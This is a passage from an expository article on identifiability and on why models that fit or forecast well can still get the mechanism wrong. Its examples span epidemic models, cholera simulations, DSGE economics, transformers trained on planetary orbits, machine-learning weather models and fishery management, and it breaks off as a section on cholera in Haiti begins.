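With an $R_0$ of 2, an epidemic can't grow once half the population is immune. The doses cover half of the smaller town, so the outbreak dies out. They cover a tenth of the larger town, where reported cases fall by only 17%. A modeler who had only the case reports from the epidemic without vaccination could fit them perfectly with a model of either town, and would have no basis for choosing between the two predictions.

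Both versions would predict the same reports if half the residents got the vaccine, or if everyone cut their contacts by a quarter. Choosing the wrong version gives a wrong prediction when the scenario involves an absolute number, such as doses or hospital beds, and the size of the error depends on the quantity being predicted. The 100,000 doses prevent fairly similar numbers of infections, about 138,000 in the larger town and 158,000 in the smaller, but they stop the epidemic only in the smaller one.

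A census doesn't always provide $N$, which in the model is the number of people among whom the disease circulates. That may be a whole city, a few districts or one occupational group. Random variation could help in principle, since an outbreak that starts with 10 cases takes a more erratic course than one that starts with 50, but one epidemic provides little information about that variation.

### What the reports do determine

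Hamelin and colleagues prove which quantities perfect reports can determine. Let $y=kI$ be the reported number of infectious people. The growth rate of $y$ is

$$h_1=\frac{\dot y}{y}=\frac{\beta S}{N}-\gamma,$$

where the dot means the rate of change over time. This growth rate falls as susceptible people become scarcer. Dividing the speed of its fall by $y$ gives $h_2$, and doing the same to $h_2$ gives $h_3$:

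$$h_2=-\frac{\dot h_1}{y}=\frac{\beta^2S}{kN^2},\qquad h_3=-\frac{\dot h_2}{y}=\frac{\beta^3S}{k^2N^3}.$$

Anyone with perfect reports can calculate all three, and combining them gives

$$\frac{\beta}{kN}=\frac{h_3}{h_2},\qquad \frac{\beta S}{N}=\frac{h_2^2}{h_3},\qquad \gamma=\frac{h_2^2}{h_3}-h_1.$$

The reports therefore determine the recovery rate and the number of people each case infects at a given moment, $\beta S/N$ divided by $\gamma$. But $k$ and $N$ appear only in the product $kN$, which is 100,000 in both towns, and taking more derivatives doesn't separate them. Hamelin and colleagues prove a similar result for cumulative case counts. *Comprehensive identifiability analysis and reliable parameter estimation for an SEIR model* (2026) shows that adding an incubation stage to the model doesn't remove the problem either.

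Even $R_0$ can't be determined without knowing what share of the population was susceptible at some point. Suppose a third town has 1,000,000 people, 800,000 of them already immune, and officials report half of all infections. If $R_0$ is 10, each early case infects two people, because only a fifth of the town is susceptible. The reports match those of the other two towns exactly. But stopping this disease in a population with no prior immunity would require 90% of people to become immune, compared with 50% for a disease with an $R_0$ of 2.

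Modelers sometimes don't even know the form of the measurement model, such as how the amount of virus in a city's wastewater depends on the number of infections. Loman, Browning and Baker (2026), in *Structural functional identifiability of unknown differential equation observation maps*, prove that the recovery rate in the SIR model is still identifiable as long as the signal always rises, or always falls, with infections. An unknown measurement function distorts the vertical axis of the graph but not the time axis, so whatever shows up in the timing of the epidemic can still be determined. Transmission and the measurement function are identifiable only up to an unknown scale.

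Loman and colleagues also prove that knowing the population size makes everything identifiable, including the measurement function. This is consistent with the example of the third town, which has the same population as the first, because their definition of identifiability compares all the curves that two versions of a model could produce from every possible starting state. A modeler with one epidemic has a curve from only one starting state, so to get a unique answer they need to know how many people were immune at the start as well as the population size.

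### Fewer infections or fewer contacts

The derivation assumes that transmission stays constant, so any slowing of the epidemic must come from the loss of susceptible people. If contacts can change, the ambiguity is much worse. Rearranging the SIR equation for new infections gives

$$\beta(t)=\frac{\text{new infections per day}}{I}\times\frac{N}{S}.$$

Assuming a lower reporting rate raises the estimates of new and current infections in the same proportion, so their ratio stays the same. The assumed rate affects $\beta(t)$ only through the estimate of $S$. A modeler can therefore choose almost any reporting rate, calculate the matching $\beta(t)$, and fit the reports perfectly.

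Suppose the modeler knows that a town has 1,000,000 people and that none were immune at the start, and sees the reports from the first example. If officials report 10% of infections, 500,000 people have caught the disease by the peak, and the curve fits with no change in behavior or transmission. If officials report 50%, only 100,000 people have caught it by the peak, and 90% of the town is still susceptible. Changes in behavior must then have cut transmission by 44% to stop the growth, and by 76% by the end of the epidemic. Any reporting rate between about 8% and 100% fits equally well.

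A specific mechanism can narrow the choice, because it doesn't allow every $\beta(t)$. In the version with 50% reporting, transmission is lowest at the end, when few people are dying. In a fear model where people respond only to current deaths, they would have relaxed by then, so this model can't produce the same reports at that reporting rate. A model in which people also respond to total deaths so far might. The reports can rule out some combinations of mechanism and reporting rate, but only if the formula for behavior is right, which is what the modeler wanted to test.

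### The same early growth with two values of R0

A parameter can be structurally identifiable and still be impossible to estimate from the available data. At the start of an epidemic nearly everyone is susceptible, so infections grow at the rate $r=\beta-\gamma$. Dividing by $\gamma$ and rearranging gives

$$R_0=\frac{\beta}{\gamma}=1+\frac{r}{\gamma}=1+rD,$$

where $D=1/\gamma$ is the average infectious period in days. If infections grow by 0.1 a day, which means doubling about every seven days, $R_0$ is 2 when people are infectious for ten days and 1.5 when they are infectious for five.

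These two epidemics respond differently to the same policy. If people cut their contacts by 40%, each case infects 1.2 people in the first epidemic and 0.9 in the second, so the first keeps growing and the second shrinks. Without intervention, about 80% of the population catches the disease if $R_0$ is 2 and 58% if it is 1.5.

The reports will eventually distinguish the two recovery rates, because the recovery rate is structurally identifiable. But when 1% of the population has caught the disease, the growth rates are 0.098 and 0.097 a day, and ordinary reporting noise would hide the difference. When 20% has caught it, they are 0.06 and 0.04. By the time the data can separate the two recovery rates, much of the damage has happened. *Stochasticity and Practical Identifiability in Epidemic Models* (2025) gives a similar example in which practical unidentifiability prevents a reliable evaluation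 of an intervention.

Modelers usually deal with this by using outside figures. Ward and colleagues, whose model lets behavior depend on reported cases and deaths, had to set strong prior distributions for the infectious period. Otherwise, they explain, high transmission with short infections could give the same reproduction number as lower transmission with long infections. They also had to specify the share of infections that officials detect. When they simulated epidemics with 25% detection, their prior let the share vary by only about one percentage point either way. For Miami, they used averages of 12% in the first wave of COVID-19 and 34% in the second. The model's estimates of true infections therefore depend largely on those outside figures.

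Their simulations also show that some quantities can be estimated without this information. Models that ignored undetected infections estimated the reproduction number over time about as well as models that included them. This agrees with the derivation for the SIR model, in which the number of people each case infects does not depend on the reporting rate if that rate is constant. However, ignoring undetected infections led to wrong estimates of how often infected people enter hospital and how fast they recover.

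### Three behavioral models in nine places

The alternatives so far use nearly the same equations with different parameter values. Gozzi and colleagues compared three models that represent behavior in different ways, using COVID-19 deaths from the first wave in Bogotá, Chicago, Jakarta, London, Madrid, New York, Rio de Janeiro, Santiago de Chile and the South African province of Gauteng. All three models divide the population into ten age groups, use the same stages of disease, and include a delay between infection and reported death.

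The mobility model takes changes in contacts from Google's records of people's movements. It squares the remaining level of movement, so a 30% fall in movement leaves 49% of normal contacts. The cautious-group model moves susceptible people into a group with a lower risk of infection as reported deaths rise, and lets them drift back later. The death-toll model multiplies transmission by

$$\frac{1}{1+\xi D(t-1)+\psi\sum_{t'<t}D(t')},$$

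where $D(t-1)$ is the previous day's reported deaths, the sum is the total number of deaths so far, and $\xi$ and $\psi$ set how strongly people respond to each. It is a version of the formula that Weitz and colleagues proposed.

Gozzi and colleagues fitted the three models to weekly deaths using the same general method as Pant and colleagues. All three reproduced the overall shape of the waves, but they fitted the tails less well in Gauteng and Rio de Janeiro. The cautious-group model had the best weighted interval score for fit in six places, and the mobility model had the best score in the other three.

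Other measures gave different rankings. The Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes models for extra adjustable numbers, favored the mobility model in five places and the cautious-group model in four. The mobility records don't add to the penalty because the modeler doesn't fit them. Bayes factors favored the cautious-group model in most places, but that model was the least accurate of the three at reproducing the size and timing of the peak.

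To test forecasts, they fitted each model to the data up to a given week, forecast the next four weeks, then added a week and repeated. The baseline forecast was the latest number of deaths, repeated for each week. The table gives the combined results for all nine places and the $R_0$ estimates for two of them, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| | Mobility | Cautious group | Death toll |
|---|---|---|---|
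| Median relative WIS | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Forecasts that beat the baseline | 60% | nearly 70% | 58% |
| $R_0$ in London | 2.54 (2.29–2.90) | 2.77 (2.43–3.20) | 2.38 (2.09–2.68) |
| $R_0$ in Santiago | 4.20 (3.96–4.42) | 1.87 (1.69–2.04) | 1.77 (1.59–1.97) |

The cautious-group model had a small but statistically significant lead overall, although the mobility model had the best median score in six of the nine places. The difference between the two models was significant in only three of those six. All three models beat the baseline in six places, including Santiago, and consistently forecast better than two simpler models that extrapolate growth curves.

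In Santiago, the mobility model had the best median forecast score, but its scores were not statistically distinguishable from those of the cautious-group model. Yet its estimate of $R_0$ was more than twice as high. If immunity were spread evenly through the population, the epidemic would stop growing at 76% immunity according to the mobility model and at 47% according to the cautious-group model. The 90% intervals for $R_0$ are far from overlapping because each is calculated on the assumption that its own model is right.

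The way the mobility model works may explain this. If movement records imply that contacts have halved, and each case still infects 1.5 people, $R_0$ must be 3. A model that infers a smaller drop in contacts from the deaths will estimate a lower $R_0$. In Bogotá and Gauteng, movement fell early in response to the global emergency, and the mobility model placed the epidemic's first turning point in March or April 2020, although cases and deaths rose afterwards. Gozzi and colleagues conclude that such estimates depend on the structure of the model and are not fixed properties of the virus.

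They also simulated data with known parameters, and their fitting method reliably recovered those parameters. None of the models showed signs of practical non-identifiability within the parameter ranges they explored. These checks make it less likely that faulty fitting explains the disagreement in Santiago. But the checks only test whether a model's parameters can be recovered from data that the model itself generated. All three models can be identifiable and still give different answers, and the checks don't show which model best describes the process behind the deaths in Santiago.

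Gozzi and colleagues recommend combining models because no single one fully captures how behavior and disease affect each other. Their combined forecasts beat the individual models in most cases. Giving more weight to models with better past scores helped only slightly, and the improvement was generally not significant. They suggest that averaging might also make estimates of the reproduction number more reliable.

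Averaging forecasts is easier to justify than averaging estimates of $R_0$, because a forecast can be checked directly against later deaths and $R_0$ cannot. The three estimates for Santiago average 2.6, which lies outside all three intervals. The cautious-group and death-toll models both assume that people respond to reported deaths, which may be why they agree on a low $R_0$. The full range, 1.8 to 4.2, shows better than the average how little the deaths constrain $R_0$.

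### Five cholera models fitted to one another's data

With simulated epidemics, researchers can check what happens when they fit the wrong model, because they know which one is right. Lee, Kelly and colleagues (2018), in *Model distinguishability and inference robustness in mechanisms of cholera transmission*, did this with five models. In all of them, cholera spreads both directly between people and more slowly through contaminated water. They differ in the details:

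- In the exponential model, people who recover lose their immunity at a constant rate.
- The dose-response model adds a limit on how much the risk rises with the amount of bacteria in the water.
- The asymptomatic model adds infected people who have no symptoms.
- In the gamma model, immunity lasts for a more regular length of time and then disappears.
- In the waning model, people gradually become more susceptible after they recover.

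Lee and colleagues used each model to simulate epidemics of 100 days and three years, with and without noise, and fitted all five models to every dataset. All five fitted the 100-day epidemics well, whichever model had generated them. For these epidemics, the Akaike information criterion, another score that penalizes extra parameters, barely distinguished the models. It usually favored the exponential or dose-response model, even when the data came from a different one.

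Lee and colleagues then cut the 100-day epidemics short and used each model to forecast the rest. Five generating models and five forecasting models gave 25 forecasts for each length of data. With 10 days of data, the forecasts were poor. With 30 days, only one of the 25 got both the size and timing of the peak right, and that was the exponential model's forecast of data generated by the dose-response model. Eleven of the forecasts still had cases growing exponentially after day 100. With 50 days, 16 of the 25 roughly captured the decline. The model that had generated the data did not always forecast best, even though the search for its parameters started at the true values.

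As in the simulations by Osi and Ghaffarzadegan, a wrong model could score better than the true one when the data covered only part of the epidemic. Longer records made the models easier to tell apart. With three years of daily data, the model that had generated the data usually fitted best, and the scores separated models with different patterns of immunity loss, but models with the same pattern often scored within a few points of each other. Health agencies rarely have three years of accurate daily counts, and the simulated data included no changes in behavior, climate or reporting.

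The study also contains a clear example of structural non-identifiability. In the asymptomatic model, 20% of infected people have symptoms, and case counts determine only a weighted average of the two direct transmission rates:

$$\beta_I=0.2\,\beta_{\text{symptoms}}+0.8\,\beta_{\text{no symptoms}}.$$

Lee and colleagues simulated data with transmission rates of 0.625 per day for people with symptoms and 0.156 for everyone else, which give an average of 0.25. Rates of 1.25 and zero give the same average, and so the same curve, as do rates of zero and 0.3125. Isolating everyone who has symptoms would halve direct transmission in the first case, end it in the second and have no effect on it in the third.

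Other parameters were identifiable in principle but hard to estimate. A lower rate of infection from water with faster decay of the bacteria gives nearly the same epidemic as a higher rate with slower decay. Estimates of both rates therefore varied widely, and estimates of $R_0$ varied with them. Underestimates of water transmission tended to come with overestimates of the decay rate.

Some estimates stayed close to the true values even when the fitted model was wrong. For the 100-day epidemics, four of the five models estimated the rate of direct transmission within 20% of its true value every time. The models were also fairly good at estimating the product of the reporting rate and the population at risk, which case counts can determine. This product was 50,000 in the simulations, which could mean 100,000 people at risk and half of the cases reported, or 1,000,000 people at risk and 5%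 reported.

Lee and colleagues also fitted the models to a 2006 cholera epidemic in Angola that caused more than 82,000 cases. The waning model had by far the best score, and in its fit almost all transmission came through water. Lee and colleagues did not conclude that gradual loss of immunity had driven the epidemic, because an earlier study with a simpler model had found substantial direct transmission. They said that testing the idea would require records of repeat infections or antibody levels. Estimates of $R_0$ for Angola ranged from 3.0 to 6.0. The dose-response model alone gave 5.9 or 3.4, depending on where the computer began its search for the best fit. At least one of those searches stopped before finding it, so part of the variation came from the computation.

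### Equifinality and open systems

The hydrologist Keith Beven uses the word equifinality for situations where many parameter sets or model structures reproduce the same data acceptably well. For example, a model that sends rain quickly over the surface and one that sends it through the soil may both match a river's recorded flow. Beven and Andrew Binley proposed running a model with a very large number of parameter sets, rejecting those that fit badly, and making predictions with all the rest, rather than looking for a single best model.

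Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz made the more general argument in *Science* in 1994 that nobody can verify a numerical model of a natural system, in the sense of showing that it is true. A mathematical proof can be complete because all its assumptions are known, but a natural system is open, meaning that things the model leaves out or only estimates keep influencing it. For an epidemic, these include travelers, weather and changes in testing. When a model matches the data, another model might match them too, or errors in the model might cancel out. For instance, the assumption that few infections go unreported can offset an exaggerated response to fear. Oreskes and colleagues accepted that a match can confirm a model, but argued that confirmation is always partial.

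The ecologist Edward Rykiel argued in 1996 that validating a model means showing that it performs well enough for a stated purpose, not proving it true. By that standard, a model can be valid for forecasting next month's reported cases and invalid for deciding how many vaccine doses a town needs. The standard is reasonable for someone who needs a forecast, and it avoids demanding a proof that no empirical science could provide. It doesn't help someone who wants to know why deaths declined slowly, because their purpose is to find the true cause.

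The argument of Oreskes and colleagues also doesn't imply that all models are equally good. Data can still raise the odds of one explanation over another, as in the calculation for a matched pattern. The data in the examples above do little or nothing to change the odds because they are equally probable, or nearly so, under explanations that differ in ways people care about.

One practical approach is to run the scenario of interest in every model that fits and trust the conclusions they share. In the two towns, every version predicts that halving contacts would stop the epidemic, and the predictions for 100,000 doses differ. But this approach is only as reliable as the set of models. With 30 days of data in the cholera simulations, many of the models wrongly predicted that cases would keep rising past day 100.

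## Models that forecast well without the mechanism

In the cholera simulations, a wrong model sometimes forecast better than the model that had generated the data. This can happen because the data are persistent, because a flexible part of the model absorbs what the equations leave out, or because the model's errors cancel.

Death tolls and people's choices often change little from one time to the next, so last week's death toll is hard to beat as a forecast, and the model that repeats a person's last choice scores well. A flexible term, such as a transmission rate that can take a new value every week, can match the effects of a lockdown, a warm spell or a mistake in the equations without representing any of them. Errors can also cancel. For example, a model that assumes twice the true number of infections and half the true fatality rate gets the number of deaths right until the extra infections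 leave it with too few susceptible people.

### Epidemic equations without behavior

*A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (Rama, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of forecasting from the same epidemic equations. The equations follow 16 age groups through infection to recovery or death, and have no term for lockdowns or fear. The mechanistic method simulates the epidemic with random variation and keeps the runs that come close to the data. The other method trains a physics-informed neural network to reproduce solutions of the equations, with a penalty for output that breaks them. It trains the network only once, then searches for the $R_0$ that makes the network's curves fit the data.

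The tests used two simulated epidemics with added reporting noise, and weekly deaths in London's first wave of COVID-19. Each week, both methods forecast the next one to four weeks, while the baseline repeated the latest number. The table gives each method's error in estimating $R_0$ and its weighted interval score (WIS) relative to the baseline's.

| | Neural network | Mechanistic model |
|---|---|---|
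| Error in $R_0$, true value 1.5 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Error in $R_0$, true value 2.0 | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| Relative WIS, simulated, $R_0$ of 1.5 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Relative WIS, simulated, $R_0$ of 2.0 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Relative WIS, London | 2.63 | 3.88 |

On the simulated data, the network came closer to the true $R_0$, but the mechanistic model forecast better. The differences in $R_0$ are small and come from one simulated dataset for each value, so they aren't enough to conclude that the network estimates it better. The network was also overconfident, because its 90% interval for $R_0$ did not contain the true value of 2.0, and its 90% forecast intervals contained only 55% of the observations in one epidemic and 32% in the other.

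In London, both methods did much worse than the baseline. Before and around the peak, they predicted about twice the actual number of deaths one week ahead, and four to seven times the actual number three or four weeks ahead. Londoners had cut their contacts, which the equations didn't allow for, whereas the latest death count already reflected the change. The baseline forecast better without representing transmission. This is not evidence against the idea that infected people infect susceptible ones, but it does show that the equations lacked something important.

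Rama and colleagues suggest that the network may have beaten the mechanistic model in London because it is flexible enough to follow epidemics that depart from the equations. There is some reason to doubt this, because they did not retrain the network on London's deaths and adjusted only $R_0$ and the average reporting delay to fit them. The two methods also used different measures of the distance between model and data, which could account for part of the gap. In any case, the network's better score can't support a different account of transmission, because both methods use the same one.

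### A macroeconomic model with mislabeled data

Many economists explain recessions and inflation with dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, in which households and firms plan ahead and choose what is best for them while random shocks disturb the economy. Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters published a standard model of the US economy in 2007. In *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective*, McDonald and Shalizi (2022) fitted it to quarterly data from 1956 to 2018 on inflation, hours worked, the interest rate, and growth in output, consumption, investment and real wages. They then tested it in two ways.

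The first test was a version of model recovery. McDonald and Shalizi simulated between 25 and 275 years of data from the fitted model and estimated its parameters again from that data. They repeated this 100 times and started each search at the true values. The forecasts improved until the model had about 100 years of data, then leveled off with errors slightly above those of the true parameters. Although these forecasts were close to the best possible, some parameters with economic meaning settled on wrong values. The estimated response of labor supply to wages, for example, was about 93% too low. The data also contained almost no information about how strongly wages follow past inflation.

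In the other test, McDonald and Shalizi swapped the model's data series, so that it might receive hours worked in place of inflation, and investment in place of hours worked. They fitted the model to all 5,040 possible arrangements of the seven series, including the correct one. They used the first 200 quarters for fitting and the last 51 for testing. The table gives the share of wrong arrangements that did better than the correct one.

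| Measure | Wrong arrangements that did better |
|---|---|
| Forecast error, as an average percentage change across series | 38% |
| Forecast error, relative to each series' variance | 51% |
| Probability of the last 51 quarters | 8% |
| Fit to the first 200 quarters, with a penalty for implausible parameters | 0% |

In the wrong arrangement that gave the last 51 quarters the highest probability, the model received output data in place of inflation, wages in place of output, inflation in place of consumption, and consumption in place of wages. McDonald and Shalizi rewrote the original paper's description of the model to match. The rewritten description makes no economic sense, but the model forecast better with this arrangement than with the correct one.

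Persistent shocks probably explain part of this, because a shock that lasts for years can make up for almost anything the equations get wrong. The model has seven kinds of random shock and seven data series. In the fit to the correct data, four of the shocks kept about 95% or more of their size from one quarter to the next.

The correct arrangement did have the best penalized fit to the first 200 quarters. If the labels made no difference, the chance of that would be 1 in 5,040, so the labels do affect the fit. But the penalty depends on ranges that economists chose for the correctly labeled economy, which gives the correct arrangement an advantage. The forecast results are also limited because the last 51 quarters, from 2006 to 2018, contain a single, very deep recession, so a few bad quarters could have decided many of the comparisons.

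The forecasts were also poor in absolute terms. The correctly labeled model had an average error of 1.39 relative to the variance of each series, while always forecasting the series' average would score roughly 1. Defenders of DSGE models rarely dispute this. According to McDonald and Shalizi, many economists say the models are meant for understanding the structure of the economy and the effects of policy, not for forecasting. The parameters are supposed to describe tastes and technology, which should stay the same when policy changes. McDonald and Shalizi reply that economists need some reason to think this model has the right structure, and that a model with the right structure should also forecast well.

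Their reply is too strong as a general rule, because a correct model of a chaotic system can forecast badly. Rochelle Edge and Refet Gürkaynak made a more specific defense along these lines, attributing the poor forecasts to central banks' close control of the economy. If a central bank offsets every rise in inflation that anyone can foresee, only the surprises remain, and even a correct model can't forecast those. This might also explain why the correct labels ranked near the middle on forecast errors. But then the forecasts can't support the model either, and the case for its structure rests on economic theory and other evidence.

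McDonald and Shalizi raise another possible defense, that official statistics may measure the theory's quantities poorly, so the series called "hours worked" may not really correspond to labor in the model. They tested only one widely used model, although they obtained very similar results for an older one. They acknowledge that rival approaches might fail the same tests.

### Predicting orbits without the force law

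The true mechanism of planetary motion is known. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions on new solar systems had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

The researchers then trained the network on a small number of additional examples to predict the gravitational force on a planet. If it had already captured Newton's laws, a few examples should have been enough, but its predicted forces were poor. They gave it a larger set of 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best described its predictions. Newton's force is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance. In five samples of solar systems,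 the search found five different formulas, all wrong. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include the distance. The same procedure recovered the correct law every time from a model that received the true positions, velocities and masses, so the search could find it.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar when they trained networks to predict the next move in the board game Othello from the moves so far. About 90% or more of the networks' top predictions were legal. When they trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. An error that leaves the legal moves unchanged does not lower a score that depends only on the next move.

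In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) dispute the implication that such networks can't represent the force. They blame two design choices in the earlier study. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so the encoding didn't indicate which positions were close together. It could also use a long history of positions, although under Newton's laws the present position and the previous one are enough to predict the next.

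Liu and colleagues trained smaller networks on continuous coordinates and tested how accurately a linear formula could read the force from a network's internal activity. With only two positions as input, the $R^2$ was about 0.999. With 100 positions, it fell to about 0.9, but the size and orientation of the orbit's ellipse could be read almost perfectly. The network with the long history seems to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue the curve, as Kepler did before Newton.

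The network with the long history also forecast better. Liu and colleagues explain that fitting an ellipse to many points averages out noise, whereas a calculation from only two positions is more sensitive to the errors in each. Someone who chose between the networks by forecast score would therefore pick the one that represents the force less well.

The evidence that the short-history network computes forces is indirect, because a quantity can be readable from a network's activity without the network using it. An ellipse fits every orbit in the training data exactly, because only the sun's gravity acts on the simulated planets. It would be a poor guide if a passing star disturbed them.

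### Weather models that miss the butterfly effect

Machine-learning weather models now match or beat the best physics-based models on many standard scores. They learn from about 40 years of reconstructed past weather and contain no explicit equations for the atmosphere.

In the real atmosphere, tiny errors grow fastest at small scales, such as that of individual storm clouds, and then spread to larger ones. This butterfly effect limits how far ahead weather can be forecast, because each halving of the error in the starting measurements adds less forecasting time than the last. Physics-based models reproduce the effect, but Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that the machine-learning models they trained on past weather did not. In those models, small errors grow at the same rate whatever their size. If errors doubled every two days,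 for example, cutting the starting error to a sixteenth would always add eight days. A scientist who trusted the error growth in these models would conclude that better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that the models forecast well partly because they lack the butterfly effect. They tested Pangu-Weather, which consists of four networks with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. The 24-hour network was skillful for 9.3 days and showed no butterfly effect. In the 1-hour network, small errors grew fast and spread upward much as in a physics-based model, but its forecasts were skillful for only 2.0 days.

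The 1-hour network has to run 24 times to forecast one day, and each run adds error, which may account for some of the drop. The same team's experiments on a simplified system with known equations strengthen the case. The system has 8 slow variables, which stand for large-scale weather, and 256 fast ones. Networks that received only the slow variables, at long intervals, forecast them with about a seventh of the error of networks that received all the variables at the finest time step. Errors in the slow variables grew about eight times as fast in the true system as in the network with the coarse data. Leaving out the fast variables removed a real source of error growth, and the score improved.

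Researchers have trained neural networks to run the weather backwards, and one made skillful predictions 6.5 days into the past. Running the physical equations backwards fails almost at once, because friction and mixing erase information and the reversed equations magnify every small error. A network that succeeds must be doing something other than solving those equations.

*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that some purely data-driven weather models have a realistic total amount of energy but transfer it unrealistically between large and small scales. A check on total energy alone would miss the unrealistic transfer.

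In *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, Gu and Last (2026) used an existing tool to break the internal activity of GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, into separate features, then switched features off. One feature responded to fixed points on the model's computing grid, even when Gu and Last rotated all the weather around the globe. It corresponds to nothing recognizable in the atmosphere, yet switching it off raised the error in a standard measure of large-scale pressure patterns by 19% two days ahead. This shows that part of the forecast skill comes from how the model handles its grid. It isn't proof of bad physics, since physics-based models need grids too.

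Other features behaved more like physical causes. Gu and Last examined GraphCast's forecasts of seven tropical cyclones. As a cyclone strengthens, air rises and rotates around its center, and the central pressure falls. Resetting a feature associated with rising air to its normal level reduced the predicted fall in pressure by a median of 2.5 hectopascals, and resetting one associated with rotation reduced it by 3.0. Resetting equally active but unrelated features changed it by less than 0.1. Strengthening the rising-air feature cut the pressure error by a median of 51%, but only when Gu and Last chose the best strength for each storm in hindsight. When they chose the strength using the other storms, the forecasts were worse than those of the unmodified model.

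Some tests suggest that these models represent real physics. *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (Hakim and Masanam, 2023) gave Pangu-Weather four classic problems unlike anything in its training data. Given a steady source of heat in the tropics, the model produced the wind pattern that theory predicts near the heat, along with waves that traveled towards the poles. Small local disturbances developed into realistic hurricanes and storms. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) fed four models perfect values of one variable, such as wind, partway through a 60-day forecast. Two of the four then improved their other variables in a physically sensible way, even in the tropics, where scientists had long assumed that this mostly fails. The models differed greatly, so good behavior in one is weak evidence about another.

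Pangu-Weather therefore responds realistically to heating but, with 24-hour steps, misses the growth of small errors. Whether it has "the mechanism" depends on the mechanism in question. Results for climate simulations are also mixed. In *AIMIP Phase 1*, Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026) found that machine-learning models simulated the climate since 1979 as well as a conventional physical model, but some of them underestimated the warming trend, and the models' predictions diverged under conditions outside their training data.

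### The forecast trap

People often need a forecast to decide what to do, but a better forecast can lead to a worse decision. *The Forecast Trap* (Boettiger, 2022) shows this with two simulated fisheries.

In one of them, a manager sets a fixed level of fishing for striped bass and river herring, and also wants to protect cormorants, which eat herring. Conservation counts for half of the manager's objective and the two harvests for a quarter each. The simulated ecosystem has five species, including three kinds of herring, but the manager can count only the bass and the cormorants. Model A treats the herring as one species and otherwise has the right food web. Model B also treats the herring as one species, but leaves out the bass's dependence on them.

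Model A forecast the bass and cormorants accurately, even though its estimates of herring growth were less reliable. Model B overestimated the bass and underestimated the cormorants, and the real numbers fell far outside its predicted range. But fishing at the best level according to model A achieved only 38% of the best possible result, and the species declined steadily, as model A predicted. Fishing at the best level according to model B achieved nearly the best possible result.

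Boettiger's other example, with a single species, makes the reason clearer. If the manager can adjust the catch every year, the best long-term policy is roughly to keep the stock at the size where it grows fastest and catch each year's growth. The model therefore only has to locate the peak of the growth curve correctly. The table gives invented numbers, in thousands of tonnes, for a fishery like Boettiger's.

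| Stock left in the water | True growth per year | Growth in model 1 | Growth in model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| 40 | 10 | 5 | 10.5 |
| 60 | 12 | 6 | 10 |
| 80 | 8 | 4 | 7 |

Model 2 is closer to the truth at every stock size, so it forecasts better. But it predicts that growth peaks at a stock of 40, and the true peak is at 60. A manager who uses model 2 keeps the stock at 40, expects to catch 10.5 a year and catches 10. One who uses model 1 keeps it at 60, expects 6 and catches 12. Because model 2's forecasts are nearly right, the manager who uses it has no reason to find out what a larger stock would yield.

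In Boettiger's simulation, a manager who updated on new data did worse than one who ignored it. The updating manager began with a 99% belief in model 1, compared each year's forecasts with the observed stock, and was nearly certain of model 2 after one update. Boettiger puts the value of this learning at −58% relative to using model 1 alone, apparently meaning a loss of more than half. With 42 candidate models instead of two, the figure was −32%.

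The trap arises only when the candidate models don't include the true one. If they had, the true model would have had the best expected forecast score and also given the best policy. Boettiger notes that two simulated examples can't show how common the problem is in practice. The suggested remedies are to consider a wider range of models, to prefer policies that work acceptably under many of them, and sometimes to try actions that none of the models recommend. Letting the stock grow for a few years would reveal model 2's error, but catches would be smaller in the meantime.

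### When prediction is enough

Someone could reply that a model doesn't need the right mechanism as long as it forecasts well. Milton Friedman gave the best-known version of this argument in his 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, where he held that economists should judge a theory by its predictions about the things it is meant to explain, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. Expert billiard players don't calculate angles and forces, but a theory that assumes they do will predict their shots well. Philosophers use the name instrumentalism for the general view that theories are tools for prediction and needn't be true.

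Friedman's standard is more demanding than a forecast score because the predictions have to cover what happens when circumstances change. Even an instrumentalist should therefore reject a model that forecasts next week's deaths well but gives the wrong answer about a vaccination campaign. The philosopher Daniel Hausman objected in 1992 that assumptions matter even to someone who cares only about prediction. Examining them helps to predict how a model will do in new circumstances, just as looking under the hood of a used car helps a buyer predict how it will run on roads the test drive didn't cover.

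The instrumentalist reply is right when people want to predict the quantity the model was scored on, under conditions like those of the test. A London hospital planning for the following week in April 2020 would have done better with the latest death count than with either method that Rama and colleagues tested. Likewise, a forecaster who needs next week's large-scale weather has little reason to avoid a model because it lacks the butterfly effect.

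A model that forecasts well without the mechanism doesn't help people who want a quantity the forecast score doesn't measure, such as $R_0$ or the number of unreported infections. Forecasting well is also not enough when the decision changes what happens next, unlike the decision to carry an umbrella, which has no effect on the rain. A catch limit, for example, changes the size of a fish stock, so a model that is accurate at the current stock size may be wrong about the size the manager should aim for.

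## Cholera in Haiti: plausible simulations and a failed projection

A vaccination campaign changes the course of an epidemic, so a model used to plan one has to get the causes right as well as the case counts. Haiti's cholera epidemic was a test of this for several models. United Nations soldiers brought the disease to the country in October 2010, nine months after an earthquake had displaced more than a million people. By early 2020, Haiti had reported more than 820,000 cases and nearly 10,000 deaths. Most of the cases came in the first two years, and only about 3,800 came in 2018.

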